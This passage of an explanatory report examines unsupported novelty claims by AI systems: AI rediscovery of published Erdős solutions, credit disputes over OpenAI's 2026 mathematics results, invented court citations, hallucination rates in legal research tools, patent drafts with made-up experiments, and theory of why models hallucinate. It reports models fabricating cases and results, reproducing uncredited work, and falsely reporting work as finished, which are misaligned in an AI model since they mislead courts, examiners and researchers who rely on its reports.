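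In problem 1089, $g_d(n)$ is the smallest number of points in $d$-dimensional space that guarantees at least $n$ different distances between them. In the plane, for example, three points can all be the same distance apart but four can't, so $g_2(2) = 4$. Erdős asked whether $g_d(n)/d^{\,n-1}$ settles down to a limit as the dimension grows. Writing $s = n-1$, for $n \geq 2$, Aletheia trapped the quantity between two bounds:

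$$\binom{d+1}{s} + 1 \;\leq\; g_d(n) \;\leq\; \binom{d+s}{s} + 1.$$

Both bounds approach $1/s!$ when divided by $d^{\,s}$, so the limit exists and equals $1/(n-1)!$. The lower bound comes from an explicit set of points. For the upper bound, Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton.

The experts eventually found the whole answer in a remark in an earlier paper, from 1981, by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's log shows that the model never opened the 1981 paper, but the 1983 sequel comes up in it many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something it absorbed in training without naming the source. A log of the model's work can't rule out that a paper, or a text derived from it, was in the training data, so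 for all three rediscovered problems the team leaves open whether Aletheia reasoned its way to the answer or partly remembered it.

The older solutions were also hard to find. One was an examination question and another a passing remark. For problem 659, a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer contained essentially the same construction but didn't cover every case. None of these sources would have come up in a search for Erdős's name and the problem's number. A searcher had to recognise the mathematics under a different description, much as Gupta and Pruthi's experts had to recognise existing work under a proposal's new terminology.

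Feng and colleagues write that human mathematicians very rarely duplicate earlier work in this way. They suggest that AI does it so often on the Erdős problems because many of the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them.

### How often does an earlier solution turn up?

A larger set of cases comes from a wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao started to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Volunteers sort each contribution by how much humans did and by what the literature already contained. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries as of 30 June 2026. For 57 problems, an AI had worked without significant human involvement and nobody had identified comparable literature. For another 24, an AI had worked in the same way but someone later identified comparable literature. In a further 37 cases, the AI built on earlier literature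 that was known from the start.

Twenty-four out of 81 is about 30%, which is not far from Aletheia's three out of eight, but the figure is unreliable. The categories overlap, so one problem can count in both groups. Volunteers decide what to list, and the wiki doesn't count failed attempts. It lists partial, incorrect and unverified solutions alongside complete ones. "Comparable" literature need not contain the same result, which makes 30% too high as an estimate of outright duplication. But some of the 57 probably have predecessors that nobody has noticed, which would make the figure too low, and the wiki is no longer updated, so later discoveries won't move them to the other group. There is no good way to tell which error is larger.

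The average also does not show the difference between obscure problems and famous ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduces a set of hard open problems for testing AI, describes many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved as obscure, forgotten until the website revived them, and solvable by small changes to well-known techniques. Liu similarly describes problem 728 as open but minor. *FrontierMath Erdős* names problems 90, 146 and 183 as notable exceptions.

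Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed the number could grow only slightly faster than $n$, and he offered $500 for a proof or disproof. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the problem was one of his favourites, and he returned to it many times after posing it in 1946. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument.

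An earlier disproof is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in a remark or an examination paper, because so many specialists would have wanted to know about it. The same goes for an earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Liu records that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude and released it as a Lean formalization with a short explanatory note. For problems like these, the absence of a known solution is strong evidence that none had been published, but for problem 397 it was very weak evidence, because hardly anyone had been looking.

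### OpenAI's ten results

For famous problems, the dispute is over how much of the proof is new rather than whether the theorem is new. The solutions to problems 146 and 183 were among ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026. An internal version of its model Astra generated the arguments. People at OpenAI then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result.

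In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) quoted part of the sentence on the day it appeared. This novelty claim is unusually sweeping because it covers ten problems in several fields and a decade of work by every other mathematician. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett, Scientific American) reported that specialists found counterevidence within days.

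One complaint concerns an OpenAI paper on sphere packing, the question of how tightly equal balls can fit together. The paper lowers the known upper limit on the density in spaces of very high dimension. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, says the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI presented as its own. He accuses the company of disregarding earlier researchers' work "in a deliberate way" and says the pattern points to research misconduct.

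The other complaint is about soficity. A group is a set of operations that combine according to certain rules, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if simpler, finite structures can approximate it well in a particular sense, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. Astra's proof gives an example of one that isn't. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute, a Hungarian research centre, says the crucial earlier results came from its own researcher Gábor Kun and from Kun's joint work with Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Thom described the new proof as "creative and at the same time elementary".

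Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argues that these papers show that work on the problem had not stalled. But he disagrees with Miller about the people involved. Miller objects to OpenAI's paper, whereas Fournier-Facio told Howlett that the company's mathematicians did their best to credit the soficity ideas in it. He objects mainly to the company's publicity, which he blames for the exaggeration.

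OpenAI removed the sentence about a decade without progress from its announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In the corrected version, each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The company also told Howlett that it would make small updates to the paper. In the announcement, OpenAI accepts responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. The passage on attribution explains only why it would be dishonest to name a human as the author of an AI's proof, and doesn't discuss credit for the mathematicians whose ideas the proofs use.

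Most readers would have understood OpenAI's original wording to mean that the field was stuck, which was false. OpenAI could have tried to defend the wording in a narrow sense, since neither of the papers behind the soficity proof showed that a non-sofic group exists, and so neither made progress on "the main result". It is much harder to say whether anybody misbehaved deliberately. A reader can compare two papers to check that credit for the 2016 sphere-packing argument is missing, but can't check the motive that way, and Fournier-Facio's account of the soficity paper counts against Miller's picture of a systematic policy.

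None of this undermines the theorems. MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture* lists the question as settled, and the people whose work was at issue have been building on the answer. Kun and Thom strengthened part of the argument, and Fournier-Facio constructed another non-sofic group with additional properties. Under the single-document rule of patent law, neither the 2016 paper nor the 2019 paper would anticipate the soficity theorem. But a result can be new even if its most important step is borrowed, and readers who are told only that the theorem is new will tend to credit the model with that step too. Jiang and colleagues describe how the organisers of First Proof, a contest in which AI systems attempt research problems whose solutions are not yet public, now have referees score attribution separately from correctness.

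### Drafts that nobody had published

A month later a dispute arose that no search of the literature could settle. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling the question. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He had obtained them with Levent Alpöge, and the two had used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, for much of their work.

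Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about their progress, and that it used a similar approach. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which he writes that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, and didn't answer when he asked again about training.

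In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, which began on 1 September. It denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and it acknowledges the pair's priority on the version of the Euler problem they solved. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the model had solved its own version of the Euler problem by totally different means. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

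Thom has raised the same question about the soficity proof. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he suspects his private ChatGPT sessions may have contributed to the proof, and that OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts.

The earlier work was unpublished, as in the dispute over the enzyme system, so even a perfect search on the day OpenAI's agents started work would not have found Buckmaster and Alpöge's proofs or Thom's chats. It would have found the papers of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they developed the strategy both teams relied on. Outsiders can't tell whether the drafts influenced the model because they can't inspect OpenAI's training data. The Week's *Proof* (2026) quotes the columnist Zeynep Tufekci, who doubts that the company itself would "even be able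 to tell".

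## What goes wrong when models draft patents and legal briefs?

Lawyers routinely make novelty claims in documents they have to sign. They state in patent applications that an invention is new, and sometimes state in briefs that no court has decided a point. Language models now draft both kinds of document. Most of the evidence about their mistakes concerns court cases the models invented, whereas a false novelty claim overlooks an earlier invention or ruling that does exist.

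### Where lawyers claim that something is new

A patent application usually makes its first novelty claim in the specification, which describes the invention, explains how to make it, and often distinguishes it from earlier work. For the three-feature text classifier discussed earlier, a model might write, "Existing systems compute embeddings but do not map them into a label space." This sounds like ordinary patent prose, but it is false if a published spam filter already does this mapping. A supported version would name the closest documents found in a search and the feature each one lacks.

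If the examiner finds the earlier spam filter, the applicant loses time and has to narrow the claim. Otherwise, the office grants a patent on something old, and companies that make spam filters may have to buy a licence or go to court to invalidate the patent.

When replying to a rejection, the applicant makes a narrower claim, that the particular document the examiner cited lacks one of the features. Anyone can check this by reading the document. A model that has seen only the abstract of the spam-filter paper might write that the paper "nowhere discloses" assigning labels, although the paper does so on page six. Such an argument can hurt the applicant even if it succeeds, because American courts hold patent owners to what they told the examiner, and a careless remark can narrow what the patent covers.

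In a legal brief, the equivalent of a patent's novelty claim is the statement that a case raises a "question of first impression", meaning one that no court has decided. Lawyers use it to persuade a judge that no precedent prevents the ruling they want. Like any novelty claim, it needs a stated scope, because a question that no court in one state has decided may have been decided in another.

Suppose a model finds no relevant case and writes in a brief that none exists, but a 2019 decision went against the brief's position. The opposing side then has to find that decision, or the judge may rule without knowing about it. Opponents without a lawyer are most at risk because they often can't afford the commercial databases where they might find the case.

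### Invented precedents

The best-known example of AI failure in court is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Two lawyers filed a brief opposing the dismissal of their client's injury claim, and it cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

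A lawyer who cites an invented case is claiming that a court has already accepted the argument, while one who wrongly calls a question a matter of first impression is claiming that no court has decided it. A clerk can expose an invented case by looking up one citation, but has to search the case law to find a real case that the brief left out. The number of invented citations therefore doesn't measure how often models make false novelty claims.

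Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main list of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), up from 1,455 in mid-May. Most involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A separate British list, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

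The problem may be easing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes largely to better models and tools. The most recent figures could still rise as he finds decisions he missed.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, were less optimistic in June. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the case citations they produced. GPT-3.5 invented or misnamed about 25% of the cases it cited. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Liu and colleagues counted only cases that don't exist or that carry the wrong name, so a real case that doesn't support the argument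 didn't count as an error. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.1, so the experiment doesn't test Charlotin's explanation for the fall during 2026.

Even a careful count of AI errors can include mistakes that AI didn't make. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that they didn't exist and couldn't explain them, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court didn't determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker of AI incidents listed *State v. Smith* anyway.

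Lists of court decisions will also miss most errors of this kind at patent offices, because an examiner who notices that a reply misdescribes an earlier document can maintain the rejection without a judge ever hearing of it. Court records do include patent suits. Liu and colleagues list a lawyer in *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, a patent suit in Kansas, among those who blamed a lack of time for not checking AI-generated citations. But the problem there was citations to case law, not a false account of the prior art.

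### How often legal research tools are wrong

Commercial research tools are supposed to prevent such mistakes by searching a legal database first and giving the results to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and some vendors advertised it as eliminating hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim in spring 2024 by comparing GPT-4 without retrieval to three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States.

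The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that it couldn't be accused of choosing questions the tools had failed. Lawyers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI also had a rate of about 17%, but its rate was that low mainly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. It answered only 19% accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI.

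LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading these rates with caution because they appear to describe older versions of the products.

*VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, gives a more favourable picture. In July 2025, the company put 200 questions from large law firms to ChatGPT and three specialised products. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while practising lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, and the results don't include Westlaw or Lexis, so the products tested may be better than average.

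Vals AI also recorded what the products did when their searches failed. ChatGPT and Midpage each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents. This is an honest report of a search, not a novelty claim such as "there is no judgment." Sometimes ChatGPT reported finding nothing and then answered from memory anyway.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, used a stricter measure, the share of answers with at least one claim that the reference material doesn't support. They built eight systems from two search methods and four models, and asked them about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. In the worst result, 48% of answers had an unsupported claim. The best system, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, had unsupported claims in 8% of its answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection. An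 unsupported claim may still be true, so these figures aren't comparable with the Stanford ones.

### The nearest thing to a false "no court has ruled"

None of these studies measured how often a tool wrongly reports that no authority exists. Some of their questions do concern missing authority. Magesh and colleagues, for example, asked for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels. There presumably isn't one, and the correct answer is to report that. The three products and GPT-4 did better on such false-premise questions than on other kinds, while Das and colleagues found high error rates on the false-premise questions that their legal experts wrote by hand. Both sets of questions were small. They also don't test for false novelty claims, in which a model reports that something doesn't exist when it does, because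 they ask about authority that is actually missing.

In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Westlaw's tool stated that the decision in *Reid v. Fargo* makes "no mention or reference" to an earlier case, *Irvine v. The Hesper*, although the court had expressly relied on it. A lawyer could use a statement like that to argue that the two cases are unconnected. But a single example does not show how often such false denials occur.

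The best available evidence on error rates concerns statutes. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested survey tools from Westlaw and Lexis, along with STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given US state has a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor compile each year.

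| Tool | Accuracy | Share of the laws it listed that were in the key | Share of the laws in the key that it listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Lexis+ AI has very low recall, as the last column shows. When asked which states may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it left out Alabama, which has a statute allowing it. A lawyer who relied on that list could have wrongly told a court that Alabama has no such law.

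The published figures also imply that when Lexis+ AI left out a law, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Its accuracy of 64% means about 593 errors. In 97 of these, it listed a law that wasn't in the key, so in the other 496 or so it left out one that was. It gave about 1,350 negative answers in total. Westlaw AI missed far fewer laws, but only because it listed so many, and half of those were wrong.

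The attorneys who wrote the answer key also missed laws, even though a team of them spends more than six months on the survey. STARA found schemes to support unemployed people who start businesses, or laws authorising such schemes, in five states that the attorneys had left off their list. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues concentrated these corrections on STARA's apparent errors, so the corrected score can't be fairly compared with the commercial tools' scores. They also had to shorten the background to each question to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit.

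Omitting a state from a list is less emphatic than stating that it has no such law, and statutes are easier to list than court decisions. Still, the test shows that a professional tool with access to the right database can miss most of the relevant laws, and that people can wrongly conclude that a law doesn't exist even after months of work.

### Who answers for the claim

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a brief in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it or making new law. The judge in *Mata* was applying the existing-law requirement when he wrote, as Hicks quotes him, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" A false claim of first impression misuses the allowance for arguments to change the law or make new law, because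 it presents an argument against precedent as an argument about an open question.

In the Nebraska case, the court held that lawyers must verify the authorities they cite whether or not they use AI. It struck the invented citations and the arguments attached to them from the brief, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline.

Some courts have added more specific rules, mostly aimed at invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A brief that wrongly claims no court has ruled on a question could still comply, since the rule covers only the authorities that the brief identifies. Older ethical rules come closer to covering such a claim. American lawyers generally must tell the court about controlling decisions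 that go directly against them if the other side hasn't. But this applies only to decisions they know about, and a lawyer who relies on a model for the search may know about fewer of them.

These mistakes can also harm clients. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, so they lost their lawyer in the middle of the lawsuit. The lawyer had relied on fictitious cases and holdings in three filings and must pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

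Anyone who signs a paper filed at the US patent office makes a similar certification under section 11.18 of the office's rules. Section 1.56 adds a duty of candour, which requires inventors and their lawyers to disclose whatever they know to be material to patentability. That duty doesn't require them to search for prior art, but if the specification says that no earlier system has a certain feature, the signer needs a reasonable basis for that claim.

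The office's April 2024 guidance on AI tools applied these existing rules to text written by models. Practitioners have to review the text themselves, and trusting the tool to be accurate doesn't count as a reasonable inquiry. The EPO's 2025 examination guidelines likewise make parties and their representatives responsible for what they file, whether or not AI helped prepare it.

These duties deter unsupported claims only if someone is likely to notice such claims, and the American patent examiners who might notice them are under pressure to reduce a backlog that stood at 838,000 applications in January 2025. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the drive to reduce the backlog puts the quality of examination at risk.

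### An automated search before examination

Applicants could correct many unsupported claims themselves if they saw the closest prior art early. The US patent office began testing this on 20 October 2025 with its Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot Program (ASAP!). An AI tool used each participating application's text and technical classification to compare it with earlier documents. The applicant received a list of up to ten documents, ranked by relevance, before an examiner started work.

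Applicants didn't have to respond. The USPTO suggested they could amend the application, ask for a delay, or abandon it and recover some of their fees. The office originally planned to accept at least 1,600 applications. It later doubled the target and extended the pilot to 1 June 2026 to gather more evidence on how well it worked (USPTO, 2026), and waived the fee (Borella, 2026). The programme has since closed. The office's page on it describes plans to collect data on how useful the lists were to applicants, but gives no results.

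The tool's design limits what an applicant can conclude from such a list. The databases the office names are all collections of patents and patent applications, so the tool could easily miss a conference paper or a product manual. It also ranks documents by similarity, so the applicant must still compare each one with the claim.

The pilot's search came after filing, whereas Crouch (2025), in *Automated Search Pilot*, had earlier proposed an automated check and certification before filing. After filing, an applicant can narrow the claims but can't add new technical content to the specification, and so may be unable to describe the detail that distinguishes the invention.

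Inventors can also ask a public chatbot to search before they file. Whitlock and Wetzel (2026), in *Hallucinations and Hits*, compared five chatbots for preliminary searches and concluded that a person needs to verify the results.

### Experiments that nobody ran

A specification must also explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Models can write a convincing explanation of something that doesn't work. In a study summarised by Stanford University, Lisa Ouellette, Victoria Fang and Nicholas Ouellette used two specialised patent-drafting tools and ChatGPT-4o to describe four technologies in fluid dynamics, two real and two hypothetical. For the real ones, the tools generally gave enough detail for a researcher to reproduce the invention, though with some errors. For the hypothetical ones, no tool produced a workable solution or flagged the failure. The researchers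 judged that many of the specifications would still satisfy an examiner.

Fabricated test results affect novelty claims because applicants often distinguish an invention from the prior art by its results. If a model makes up a test in which a new catalyst outperforms an old one, the supposed difference between them is also made up.

Chin's *Warranting Words* argues that patent specifications should contain evidence that the inventions they describe are real, such as laboratory data, a validated simulation, or a defined test together with evidence that the test is reliable. Chin would not require a working prototype. Under an existing rule, a specification must reasonably convey that the inventor possessed the invention. Chin would interpret this rule to require that the specification also give readers reason to believe the invention is real. Fang and the Ouellettes go further and would have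 inventors either build at least some version of the invention before filing or meet stricter disclosure standards.

An obvious objection to making inventors build before they file is the cost of early tests, which a large company can pay more easily than a lone inventor. Patent law has long let inventors file before they build anything, and nearly half of biotechnology patents already rely on hypothetical examples, according to research that Chin cites. Lisa Ouellette sees "enormous promise" in AI drafting tools because they could make patents cheaper and access to them more equal, and requiring inventors to build first would reduce that benefit. Chin's version is cheaper but easier to cheat, because a model can invent a test protocol and a table of results as readily as a catalyst, and examiners have no laboratories to check them in. The proposal would therefore work mainly by making false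 data riskier to submit, which would deter dishonest applicants less than careless ones.

Leaving things as they are puts later inventors at a disadvantage, though. A published application becomes prior art even if the office never grants a patent on it. Fang and the Ouellettes warn that examiners may wrongly reject real inventions because earlier AI-written documents describe them without explaining how to make them work. Legally, such a document shouldn't anticipate the invention. But American examiners may presume that a published document explains enough, so the person who got the invention to work would have to prove that the earlier text didn't.

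## Why do language models claim novelty without evidence?

The AI Scientist may have labelled micro-batching "novel" for several reasons. The underlying model had learned to write from papers that present their ideas as novel. It may have lacked reliable information about who used the technique first. Its training may have favoured confident answers over admitting ignorance, or reporting success over reporting failure. More than one of these explanations probably applies to most unsupported novelty claims. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from other kinds of error, such as giving wrong birthdays or falsely reporting that work is finished.

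### Phrases that come with the genre

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining. If that text includes many research abstracts, the model will learn to write abstracts like them, and abstracts often contain claims of novelty.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, counted explicit novelty claims in the abstracts of articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment of research quality. Of 98,820 abstracts, 17.5% contained at least one of 282 three-word phrases that usually signal a novelty claim, such as "a novel approach". The most common was "the first time". The true share could be higher, because the list leaves out rarer wordings, or lower, because nobody checked each match in context.

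Researchers increasingly describe their work as novel. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, tracked 139 promotional adjectives in 2.4 million abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2020. "Novel" rose more than any other, by 524 uses per million words, or 803%. By 2020, it appeared roughly once for every nine abstracts. Grant applications use such words even more often. *Hype or not?* (2025) counted 161,469 uses of eleven novelty adjectives in 84,299 NIH application abstracts, or nearly two per abstract.

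A language model learns from research papers how to claim novelty but seldom how to check for it, because an abstract rarely describes the search behind the word "first". Researchers also often drop a project without publishing when they discover that someone has already had the same idea. The training data therefore contains many claims that an idea is new and few accounts of finding out that it wasn't.

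In human-written papers, claims of novelty are a weak signal of actual novelty. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) found that papers with higher measured novelty devoted more of their introductions to claims of new theory and new results, but the correlation was negative for words that promote a new method. A language model can produce the same wording without doing any of the reading that makes it informative when people use it.

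Writing with a model's help may make papers more promotional. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million papers and scored each abstract by how many words typical of AI text it used, such as "delve". In the four scientific fields compared, the quarter of recent abstracts with the highest AI scores contained about 30% more promotional words than the quarter with the lowest. The comparison is slightly circular, because "groundbreaking" counts as both an AI-typical word and a promotional one. It also can't separate the effect of the tool from the habits of the people who use it.

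Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) report in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* that sensational language in NeurIPS abstracts rose from 1.10 to 1.69 words per hundred between 2015 and 2024. The gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. This timing suggests that language models may have contributed to the rise, but it doesn't establish that they did, because the rise began years earlier, as it did in medicine.

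*SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models arrived, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. Models may therefore make claims sound firmer mainly by removing hedges. The count didn't include "to our knowledge", but if models remove that phrase too, editing would turn an honest novelty claim into an unsupported one.

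A language model that imitates abstracts can repeat their claims of novelty without giving reasons for them. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write new abstracts from the text of published papers. A reader in their survey thought it peculiar that one of these abstracts called the solution novel "without even discussing the flaws of existing research".

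### Errors that pretraining makes likely

Imitation explains the wording of a novelty claim, but not why the claim is so often false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining would produce some false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. The paper compares writing valid statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them.

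Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now imagine a test that consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an "error" otherwise. A model that rarely writes errors must give them low probabilities, so it will do well on the test. It follows that a model that does badly on the test must also write errors:

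$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's statements that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items it misclassifies. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output with how often they occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

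Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, so it will fail the test on that person. If it answers anyway, it will usually give a wrong date.

How many facts are like this? Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already given an estimate, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the bird species on your list are ones you have seen only once, there are probably many more that you haven't seen at all. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how much the text leaves out. Their bound is

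$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \text{small corrections}.$$

If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

The bound covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and Vempala find no such statistical pressure on arithmetic, or on facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of articles and books. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model would name an invented paper as the closest earlier work when real papers are well documented. They suggest the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to fit much more than article titles into its weights.

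Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked what it is about a model that makes hallucination unavoidable. Their answer is that it writes anything outside its training data, which they call innovation. Let $g(U)$ be the probability that the model produces a statement it never saw, $g(H)$ the probability that it produces a false one, $K$ the largest possible number of true statements, and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements. Then on average

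$$g(H) \;\geq\; g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right).$$

Because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, $K/|U|$ is close to zero, and nearly every statement the model generates that isn't in its training data is false. More data doesn't help as long as the model keeps generating new statements at the same rate.

The theorem doesn't prove that models can't have new ideas. It assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't account for a model that reasons from what it has read. It also defines a true statement as one that the source of the training data might contain, so a correct proof counts as a hallucination if that source would never contain it. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's output may allow it to innovate with fewer errors. Lean gives that kind of feedback on whether a proof is correct, but no comparable checker exists for whether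 the proof is new.

In a small experiment, researchers trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges didn't accept as possible reviews. They left open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

### No training text settles a universal negative

No single document can establish a universal negative, such as the claim about micro-batching, the way an obituary can establish a birthday. Even if a model had memorised all of its training data, that would show only that the idea was absent from that data. In practice, a model can't list its training data either, so it can't distinguish an idea that was missing from the data from one that it didn't retain.

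The problem is worse because the truth of a novelty claim depends on who makes it and when. A paper's claim to present "the first method" for some task may well be true, but the same claim is false for anyone who proposes the method later. A model that learns the claim along with the method may repeat it as its own, so even perfectly accurate training text can teach false novelty claims. The theorems don't cover this because they treat each statement as permanently valid or invalid.

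The bounds also lose much of their force here. "New" and "not new" are only two possible answers, so $|V|/|E|$ is no longer small, and the first inequality becomes trivial. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer. With two choices it reduces to

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{opt},$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error rate on the recognition test that any model of the same family could achieve. If no model of a given type can tell old ideas from new ones, in other words, none can label them reliably. Gupta and Pruthi's experiment suggests how hard this is without a search, since neither of their models recognised more than a third of the disguised copies from memory.

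This theorem doesn't determine which way the errors go. A model that can't tell old ideas from new ones could just as well call everything old. The tendency to say "new" must have another cause, and the conventions of research writing are an obvious candidate.

### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests work against this because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing is the better policy however small $p$ is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

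OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
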